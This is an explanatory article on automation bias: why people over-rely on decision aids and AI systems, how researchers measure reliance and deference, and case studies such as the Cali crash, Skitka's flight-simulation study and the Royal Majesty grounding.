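# Automation bias: why people over-rely on automated decision aids, and what human-like presentation changes

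## What automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to use the output of an automated aid as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information. For example, a driver turns the wrong way into a one-way street because her navigation device directs her there, using a map made before the council changed the direction of traffic. She could catch the error from the no-entry sign in plain view at the corner or from the parked cars, which all face her, but she relies on the device instead of looking.

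Her automation bias is separate from the fault in the device, which is its old map. She probably had the bias on earlier trips too, when the map was right and following it without checking did no harm. People get into this habit because most automated aids are right most of the time. The psychologist Skitka grants in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a four-year research programme, that planes fly safely and power plants run more efficiently with such aids. She is concerned about indiscriminate reliance on them, which produces errors of its own.

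### The vocabulary

Researchers use several everyday words in narrow senses. The driver supplies an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision aid | A system that reports, diagnoses, scores or recommends while a person keeps the final decision | The device proposes a route; the driver steers |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not report it | The device shows no closure ahead, and the driver passes three signs for a closed bridge without taking them in |
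| Commission error | Acting on an aid's wrong output without checking it, or against contrary evidence | The turn into the one-way street |
| Complacency | Monitoring an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant | The driver stops reading road signs in a town where the street layout changes every month |
| Trust | An attitude towards the aid, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire | The driver rates the device six out of seven for dependability |
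| Reliance, or deference | Behaviour: doing what the aid recommends, or not acting when it is silent | The driver takes the turn on the screen |
| Over-reliance | Following wrong output | She takes the turn when the map is out of date |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting correct output | She ignores a correct detour and sits in a traffic jam |
| Verification | Checking the aid's output against independent information before acting | She looks at the sign on the corner, then turns |

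Trust in a device differs from reliance on it, so a finding about trust does not establish how people behave. A driver may write on a questionnaire that she has little faith in her navigation device and still follow it through a strange city because she has no better plan. Another may rate it highly but ignore it on the way to work because he knows the road. Complacency also differs from omission and commission errors, which are single events. It is a way of monitoring over time, and a complacent driver with a good map can go for years without an error.

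*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, opens with a fatal crash. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a valley towards Cali in Colombia. To set their course, they typed part of the code for a navigational beacon near the city into the flight management computer, which returned a list of beacons with matching codes. The first entry was a beacon at Bogotá, well behind the aircraft. The crew selected it out of habit, the aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá, and shortly afterwards it hit the side of a mountain. The list was accurate, but the crew treated its order as a recommendation, which makes this a subtle commission error.

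### From "complacency" to "automation bias"

The idea grew out of aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers sometimes failed to check automated systems because they assumed all was well, and people who studied the resulting incidents called this complacency. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency as a self-satisfied lack of watchfulness based on an unjustified belief that the system is in good order. In 1981 Wiener, an early writer on cockpit automation, described it as a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion" (quoted in Dzindolet and colleagues). Researchers can't observe suspicion directly, so they measure complacency through visible behavior, such as how often a pilot looks at an instrument.

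Both descriptions attribute the fault to the operator's frame of mind. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) attributes it to the job, drawing mainly on industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that a designer who considers the human operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor whether the automatic system runs correctly and take over when it does not.

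Taking over a process requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with the fewest possible adjustments, but after a long spell of monitoring may overshoot and set it oscillating. Operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has gone wrong. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an emergency does not have that time.

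Bainbridge draws on experiments from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that an employer cannot give the monitoring to someone unskilled, because that person would not know what to look for.

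In her most far-reaching argument, Bainbridge calls checking a computer's decisions an impossible task for the human operator. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, since it works faster and takes more variables into account. The operator cannot follow those decisions in real time, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. If his judgement were good enough for that, the company would have had less need of the computer.

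She reports no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, so it may have little bearing on a manager who reads one candidate's score after another. But the argument about judgement does not depend on the task being monotonous. It applies wherever people must approve the output of a system that their employer bought because it outperforms them.

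Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. Airlines and regulators had pushed for automated cockpits to reduce human error, but Mosier and Skitka suspected that the aids also created opportunities for new kinds of error. In a 1996 text quoted by Dzindolet and colleagues, they defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort.

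"Automation bias" covered more than "complacency" did. Complacency could explain why a pilot failed to notice a fault, but it explained less well why pilots in cockpit experiments acted on a false message when a correct instrument was beside it. Skitka's definition of a commission error includes two different lapses. One driver follows a device past a no-entry sign because she never looks at the sign, while another sees it and concludes that the device must know something she does not. Making drivers look at the sign would correct the first lapse but not the second.

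Dzindolet and colleagues describe three possible reasons that Mosier and Skitka offered for such behaviour. The first is that people try to limit mental effort, and accepting the aid's answer takes the least. The second is that people see the computer as an authority more reliable than they are. The third is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share with the computer, as members of a group often do. Dzindolet and colleagues build on this comparison with groups by treating a person and a computer as a team.

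### Misuse and disuse

People also ignore aids, which none of these reasons explains. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She linked this to how much skill matters to the people who have it, since a monitoring-only job deprives an operator of both practice and status.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished over-reliance on automation, which they called "misuse", from neglect or under-use, which they called "disuse". Misuse can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. They defined "use" as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off, and "abuse" as designers automating functions, and managers introducing them, without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation, much as in Bainbridge's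 account, and can encourage both misuse and disuse.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. In a hypothetical example, a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks, it will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times for nothing. The alarm is accurate by most standards, yet about ten out of eleven alarms are false. Operators who hear it can reasonably learn to ignore it, but they will then miss real faults too.

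*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each failure. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Disuse like this overlaps with what later researchers named algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice but would accept the same advice from a person.

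For years, researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and combined them in one model based on attention. In this model, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias appears when decision aids are imperfect, and it leads to both omission and commission errors. The two overlap in omission errors. An observer may not be able to tell whether an operator who missed a fault was too busy to check or took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong.

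### Two terms that are easy to confuse with it

Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in a system's outputs, for instance against one group of people. Automation bias occurs in the system's users, and can occur even when the outputs have no skew. Suppose a hiring aid gives applicants over fifty lower scores than their work would justify, because the company's past managers rarely hired people of that age. A recruiter who relies on the score instead of reading the application turns that skew into rejections, including ones she would have noticed were wrong had she read the file.

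Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to a system. Anthropomorphic framing is a designer's or employer's presentation of the system as human-like through its name, face, voice, wording or stated role. Either can occur without the other. The driver who calls her plain grey navigation device stubborn is anthropomorphising it without any framing, while her neighbour may think of a device with a cheerful voice and a first name as a map. Whether framing leads to anthropomorphism and whether either leads to more deference are separate empirical questions. If diffusion of responsibility is part of the explanation for automation bias, people might share responsibility more readily with an aid in the role of a colleague than with a gauge.

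### Present AI systems

The early research dealt with aids that had one narrow job, such as monitoring an engine. General-purpose AI systems can perform a wide variety of tasks, and at least 700 million people now use the leading ones every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report is a survey of the evidence, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition and leaves out bias in the systems themselves, but it still covers automation bias, which it treats as a risk to people's ability to make their own decisions.

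The paper defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Read literally, this would exclude the driver who never looks at the sign, since she has no contradictory information to discount. But the definition is evidently meant to cover her, because the paper cites studies in which users overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag, as well as studies in which users acted on its incorrect advice.

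They conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, citing evidence from fields including medical diagnosis and from an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants. They also see similar patterns in everyday use. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views afterwards. This stretches the original concept, because a pilot can check a warning message against a gauge, but it is harder to say how someone forming an opinion would verify a suggestion.

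Bengio and colleagues explain automation bias much as researchers did in the 1990s: users overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement better than their own, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. They also report a study relevant to Bainbridge's worry about unused skills, in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after AI support was introduced, though they call for more research before anyone draws firm conclusions about lost skills. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that automation bias has already caused harm outside the laboratory, from false legal accusations to deaths.

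The size and duration of the effect appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. Bengio and colleagues add that outside researchers have little access to records of how people use chatbots in practice, and that few studies follow the same users over a long period.

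## How deference is measured, and when it counts as a mistake

Suppose an insurance claims reviewer uses a decision aid that labels each claim valid or invalid. The label is either right or wrong, and she either follows or rejects it, so each claim has four possible outcomes.

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Correct use of the aid | Under-reliance |
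| Advice wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Researchers measure reliance on advice with two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a reviewer who accepts all advice has an under-reliance rate of zero, and one who rejects all advice has an over-reliance rate of zero.

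The table also fits an alarm, if researchers count its silence as advice. Omission and commission errors then both fall into the over-reliance cell.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, the reviewer working alone decides 80 correctly and the aid labels 90 correctly. Their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to be wrong on the claims she gets wrong than on the others. Both are therefore right on 72 claims and both are wrong on 2, while only the reviewer is right on 8 and only the aid is right on 18.

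If she follows every label, she corrects 18 of her own errors and adopts 8 of the aid's, so her total falls from 20 errors to 10. The 8 new errors affect claimants whose claims she would have decided correctly without the aid.

Her total number of errors depends only on the aid's accuracy, since she always ends up with its answer. The number of new errors depends on how much her mistakes overlap with the aid's. If the aid had learned from her past decisions and failed only on claims that she also gets wrong, following it would still leave 10 errors, but none of them would be new. In the original example, a reviewer who could always tell whether her own answer or the aid's was right would make only 2 errors.

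### Giving up a right answer for a wrong one

The over-reliance rate includes cases in which the aid may have changed nothing. On the two claims where both the reviewer and the aid are wrong, she would have made the same mistake alone, but her decision counts as over-reliance because it matches wrong advice. To isolate the aid's influence, researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then count how often they switch from a right answer to the aid's wrong one. Medical researchers call this switch a "negative consultation".

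Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The two-week "wash-out" gave them time to forget their first answers. The AI system improved their performance overall, but the rate of negative consultation was about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

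Every expert worked unaided first, and no group repeated the task without the AI system. An expert may well give two different numbers for the same patch, so ordinary inconsistency could account for some of the 7%.

Rates of this kind also depend heavily on the denominator. The claims reviewer who follows every label gives up a right answer eight times. Those eight claims are 8% of all claims, 10% of the claims she first had right, 31% of the 26 claims on which she and the aid disagreed, and 100% of the claims on which she could have made this mistake.

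### How far an estimate moves

Many aids give a number instead of a label. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If the reviewer first estimates a car repair at £2,000, the aid suggests £3,000, and she settles on £2,300, the weight of advice is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she fully adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. They also cite a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI support, in which the mean weight was about 0.54.

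They also note that a weight of one half is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, because averaging two independent estimates cancels part of the error in each. This works best when the two are about equally accurate. If both are unbiased, the best weight for the advice is the person's error variance (the average squared error) divided by the sum of the two variances. If the aid's typical error is half the reviewer's, its variance is a quarter of hers and the best weight is 0.8, so her weight of 0.3 is far too low. It is too high if the aid's typical error is twice hers, because the best weight is then 0.2.

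The formula also behaves badly in some cases:

- It has no value when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero.
- It gives extreme values when the two are close. A reviewer who starts at £2,990, hears £3,000 and settles on £2,960 has a weight of −3.
- Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This makes the statistics easier but hides people who moved away from the advice or overshot it.

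One alternative divides the size of the person's shift by that shift plus the remaining distance to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. A reviewer who starts at £2,000, is advised £3,000 and drops to £1,500 scores 500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.25, the same score she would get for moving a quarter of the way towards the advice.

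Rosbach and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that estimates how much the expert's first answer and the AI system's estimate each contributed to the final answer. The expert's first answer contributed slightly more, and the AI system's share grew under time pressure. They interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that people give disproportionate weight to a piece of information because they have seen it. However, the split was close to equal, which they describe as generally rational. Establishing a bias would also require comparing how accurate the experts and the AI system were.

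### Three ways to score the same behaviour

Since about 2023, many experimenters have tried to measure "appropriate reliance", the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured it through behaviour, after searches that returned 729 results. They found three views of what to count, which classify the same eight possible cases differently. Ten papers took the "traditional" view, ten the "appropriateness" view, and two the "dominance" view.

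| Own answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
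| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the person's first answer and compares only the advice with the final decision, as the two basic rates do. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers only cases in which either the person's first answer or the aid's advice was right, but not both. Its first measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person ends up right. Its second, relative self-reliance, is the share of cases with a right first answer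 and wrong advice in which the person stays right. The dominance view concerns how much the technology influences people, for good or ill. It therefore classes giving up a wrong answer for the aid's right one as "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers use "over-reliance" only for a mistake.

Three hypothetical reviewers of the 100 claims above illustrate the difference. The first follows every label, and the second never changes her first answer. The third has some ability to tell whether she or the aid is right. She accepts the aid's correction on 15 of the 18 claims where only the aid is right, and keeps her own answer on 6 of the 8 where only she is.

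| Reviewer | Errors | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every label | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Never changes her answer | 20 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Tells the difference, mostly | 7 | 40% | 3% | 83% | 75% |

The reviewer who never changes her answer has an over-reliance rate of 20% although the aid has no effect on her, because she makes two of the aid's ten mistakes independently. Schemmer and colleagues criticize the traditional view because its rate cannot distinguish the aid's influence from coincidence. The appropriateness measures avoid this problem, but they don't reflect how often the disagreements occur. A reviewer's poor relative self-reliance could do her company very little harm if the aid is almost never wrong when she is right.

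Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of the 22 papers reported over-reliance, 8 reported under-reliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot show whether a person reached the right answer by judgement or by accepting all the advice. Researchers use these terms loosely, and the review itself is an example. Its main text defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, but its appendix counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, as a share of all initial disagreements. The reviewer who follows every label would have an over-reliance rate of 100% by the main text's definition and 31% by the appendix's. The appendix also inverts the formula for the weight of advice.

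All these measures require a known correct answer. Most experiments use classification tasks, which have one, but Raees and Papangelis point out that text from generative AI often doesn't. Someone who accepts a chatbot's draft of a letter may rely on it too much, but a researcher can't simply mark the draft right or wrong.

### The comparisons a study needs

To attribute an error to the aid, a researcher needs a control group that handles the same cases with the same information but no aid. If 30% of people who receive wrong advice give the wrong answer, and 25% of people without advice give the same answer, the advice explains at most a small part of the errors. The study also needs cases with correct advice, because wrong advice alone can show only the harm of deferring and not the benefit.

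To show that people defer to automation in particular, a study should give another group the same wrong advice from a person. Otherwise the result may show only that people take advice. When participants answer twice, a further group should answer twice with no advice in between, to measure how often people change their minds unprompted. These choices affect how results can be interpreted, and researchers have disputed whether one trial with physicians measured automation bias at all.

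Studies also differ in when participants see the advice. In a sequential design, participants answer, see the advice and then answer again. In a concurrent design, they see the advice along with the case. Twenty of the 22 papers used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Only the sequential design lets researchers see whether someone changed their mind on a particular case. But it makes people think before they see the advice, which many workplaces don't require, so it may understate how much a recruiter defers to a score at the top of an application. A concurrent design is closer to that situation, but researchers can then only compare the aided group's results with those of an unaided group.

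### When checking pays

The reviewer who follows every label makes half as many errors as she would alone, so it is not obvious that she is doing anything wrong. Whether she ought to check depends on what a check costs and what it achieves. Let p be the chance that the aid is wrong, c the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and k the cost of the check. Without checking, her expected loss per claim is p × L. If she checks, she pays k and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so her expected loss is k + p × (1 − c) × L. Checking is better when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

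p × c × L > k

Suppose a wrong decision costs £500, and calling the garage catches 80% of the aid's errors but costs £10 of her time. If the aid is right 90% of the time, a call saves 0.10 × 0.8 × £500 = £40 on average, so she should make it. If the aid is right 99% of the time, the call saves only £4 on average, so she should not. The call breaks even when the aid is right 97.5% of the time. With the 99% aid, checking every claim would be worthwhile only if a wrong decision cost more than £1,250.

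The rule assumes that a check never makes her reject right advice, but checking the aid against her own unaided opinion can do that. She disagrees with 8 of the aid's 10 errors, but also with 18 of its 90 right answers. If she overrode the aid whenever she disagreed with it, she would be back at 20 errors, so the policy would be bad even if it took no time. A useful check gives her better information than she already has, as the call to the garage does.

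She can still use her own opinion to decide which labels to check. With the 90% aid, the chance that the label is wrong rises from 10% to 31% when she disagrees with it (8 claims out of 26). With the 99% aid, it rises from 1% to about 4%, and the call is then worth about £15.50, more than it costs. So a reviewer with a very reliable aid may be right to accept most labels unchecked, but wrong to do so when a label contradicts her own reading of the file. This is why following the aid despite contrary evidence is a more serious lapse than not looking for such evidence.

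### Moray and Inagaki's objection

The same reasoning applies to an operator who watches several instruments. Looking at one gauge takes attention from the others, so an operator should look only occasionally at a gauge that hardly ever goes wrong. In 2000, Moray and Inagaki argued that even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will miss some faults, because some come and go between looks. For instance, if the best schedule is to check a gauge every ten minutes and each fault shows for only four minutes, the operator will miss about six faults in ten. A researcher who records only missed faults cannot distinguish this operator from a careless one. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's view that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

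Parasuraman and Manzey accept this point in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* but do not reject the concept. They argue that researchers must compare an operator's checking with a normative standard, a calculation of how often someone in that position ought to check. This requires a record of where people looked, which some later experiments obtained by logging the information participants opened before deciding.

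It also requires agreement on the standard, which is hard to obtain. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to set one for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model scores each way of dividing attention by its efficiency and finds the best. When the modellers applied it to data from an earlier experiment, participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, which supports the charge of poor monitoring. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as they got used to a system that rarely failed.

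According to this model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in the claims example reliability determines whether to check at all. Two standards can therefore lead to different judgments of the same operator, depending on which costs they include.

A standard must also specify whose loss counts. The reviewer spends her own time on a check, but the claimant bears much of the loss if she skips it, so not checking may be sensible for her and a mistake for the company. In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance summarises, Innes-Jones suggests replacing the word "complacency" with one of two explanations: the person either did not perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. Under the rule, the first person has underestimated p or L, while the second has judged them correctly and decided the check is not worth k. Information about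 the aid's error rate might change the first person's behaviour, but the second already knows it.

Stakes also affect how far experiments apply to working life. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely when the right answer matters to them, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet. Yet the participants in 20 of the 22 papers were lay people, mostly crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. A crowd worker who earns the same whatever she answers loses almost nothing by accepting wrong advice, and checking it takes time. Accepting it is not a mistake under the rule, but a manager who accepts a hiring score without checking it may wrongly deny an applicant a job.

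## Missing problems the aid does not report

An aid that raises alerts is silent most of the time, which gives its user nothing to accept or reject. A user who relies on that silence does nothing. When the aid misses a problem, the problem appears on another instrument, but the user is looking elsewhere. These omission errors are hard to see as they happen because nobody takes a wrong turn or enters a wrong figure.

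### How an alert changes monitoring

Suppose a technician in a control room watches four gauges while she adjusts a pump by hand and fills in a log. Without an aid, she learns of a fault only by looking at them, so she looks often. Her employer then installs an aid that sounds an alert when a gauge leaves its normal range.

At first she checks every alert against the gauge and finds that the aid is right. She also glances at the gauges between alerts and almost always finds nothing, because the aid has already announced most of the faults. Meanwhile the pump responds to whatever she does, and the log falls behind if she leaves it. Each glance at the gauges takes time from those tasks for little benefit, so she shifts her attention to the pump and the log.

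She also starts to treat the aid's silence as evidence that all is well, which is reasonable. Suppose a gauge is out of range on 1 in every 100 occasions when she might look, and the aid reports 94% of these faults and never raises a false alert. When the aid is silent, the chance of a fault is only about 1 in 1,650, provided the aid is working normally. If the cable to its sensor comes loose, the aid is silent whatever the gauge shows, so the chance of a fault is 1 in 100 again, and she cannot tell from the silence that anything has changed.

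When the aid does not report a fault, the operator can find it only by checking the gauge. If the gauge returns to normal before she next looks, she never learns that the aid failed, so she trusts it as much as before and the failure gives her no reason to check more often.

The attention account of complacency predicts that people will miss unreported faults mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. It does not assume that they are lazy or careless.

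### Competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found this pattern in two experiments. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to spot themselves. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

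Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for participants whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied.

Boredom does not explain this result well, because the people who only monitored had the duller job and performed best. Complacency also does not seem to require a good record, since the constant condition included people whose routine performed poorly throughout. Moray and Inagaki argue in defence that even a well-run schedule of checks will miss some faults. This is more convincing when the aid is dependable than when it regularly misses malfunctions.

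The malfunctions in these experiments were frequent, but in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once. One group did all three flight tasks at the same time, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple vigilance task, watching a plain display for a signal. People who did all three tasks were worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. They were also more likely to notice the failure in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the last ten.

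The simple vigilance group declined in the same way, which agrees with Bainbridge's point about how long people can watch a display where little happens. But the group that only monitored the engines detected the failure equally well early and late. Both competing tasks and a monotonous display can therefore reduce detection over time. This decline contrasts with the sampling model result from a similar simulation, in which monitoring became more efficient as the session went on.

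### The 80-student flight study

These experiments compare different kinds of automation and task. To measure how much an alerting aid helps or hurts performance, a study also needs a group that handles the same events without the aid. The first study in Skitka's NASA report includes such a group.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when one or more of four gauges entered a red zone. If nobody responded within ten seconds, the gauge returned to a safe reading.

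Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The other half had only the gauges and the map. The experimenters warned the students with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong directive on 6.

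The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. They also made commission errors on an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the instruments contradicted the aid each time. Only one of them made no commission error, and 23% made all six. But they gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68 for the students without the aid.

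| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The last figure for wrong directives comes from subtraction. The totals match only if the students without the aid received full credit for the six wrong directives, which they never saw. The aid therefore prevented about 11 errors by its users and caused about 6. It is worth having if all errors are equally serious, but not if the errors it causes are more than about 1.8 times as serious as the ones it prevents.

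Skitka notes that the students with the aid scored almost exactly the same as the aid's own reliability, 88%. They got about 5 of the correctly announced events wrong and got right between 5 and 6 of the 12 on which the aid failed, so the two nearly cancelled out. A student who always followed the aid would also have scored 88%, but the matching score doesn't mean that these students did so.

The scoring was also lenient on the six unannounced events, counting any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button. This may partly explain why students without the aid scored 97% on those events but only 82% on the 88 ordinary ones. The same rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the difference between them.

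One figure in the report appears to be wrong. In her discussion, Skitka says students with the aid were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%. The 65% matches their rate of commission errors (following the aid's wrong directives), which was 3.92 out of 6. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the journal version of the study. The trade publication Aviation Today took its figures from that version and reported that students missed 41% of unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, and followed 65% of the wrong directives.

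Other studies found omission errors among pilots in simulators and among clinicians reading mammograms on which a computer had left a cancer unmarked. In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, having a second crew member did not significantly reduce these errors.

### What the students believed and what they gained

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were correct, when both figures were 94%. They still missed about two in five of the events it failed to announce, which again shows how much reliance can differ from trust.

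Students also tended to make more errors of both kinds if they thought the aid helped them respond more accurately or let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. The belief about off-loading had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This fits the idea that people share responsibility with a computer as they would with a colleague.

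Skitka measured perceived reliability as the percentage of events on which students thought the aid had failed. This percentage correlated negatively with errors, so students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. Skitka's written conclusion, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, seems to have the relationship backwards.

Even with the sign corrected, this result does not show that scepticism prevents errors, because students answered the questionnaire after the flights. Those who had caught the aid's failures had more reason to report that it failed often than those who had missed them.

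The joystick task is a better test of the attention account, because if the aid frees people to concentrate on other work, those who have it should track the target better. Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between the groups, and they reported equal difficulty and effort. The students therefore seem to have gained nothing on the main task by watching the gauges less, which also weakens the defence that they made a sensible trade. However, Skitka recorded button presses and joystick movements, which don't show where the students looked. They may have looked at the gauges less often, or just as often but waited for a message before acting.

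### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. The autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current, and the ship drifted slowly west. It ran aground near Nantucket Island at 22:25 the next day, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. This was about 33 and a half hours after the cable came apart, not the 24 hours that Lee and See give. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

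The receiver reported the change by chirping for one second and showing the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small characters. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. Its manufacturer had designed it to mark the position data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, so the map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned track.

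The NTSB concluded that the officers relied on a different alarm. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This alarm had usually sounded when the GPS signal briefly became unreliable on earlier voyages, so the officers had reason to expect it to alert them to a GPS problem. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings and agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm could not detect the fault. A second alarm, for shallow water, was silent because someone had left it at its harbour setting of 0 metres. At the usual 3 metres, it might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

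The officers' hourly position checks on a paper chart also depended on the GPS, because they copied the coordinates from the receiver. The ship had an independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer and the navigator told investigators that they sometimes compared the two systems. The second officer, who had the last watch, treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to check the GPS.

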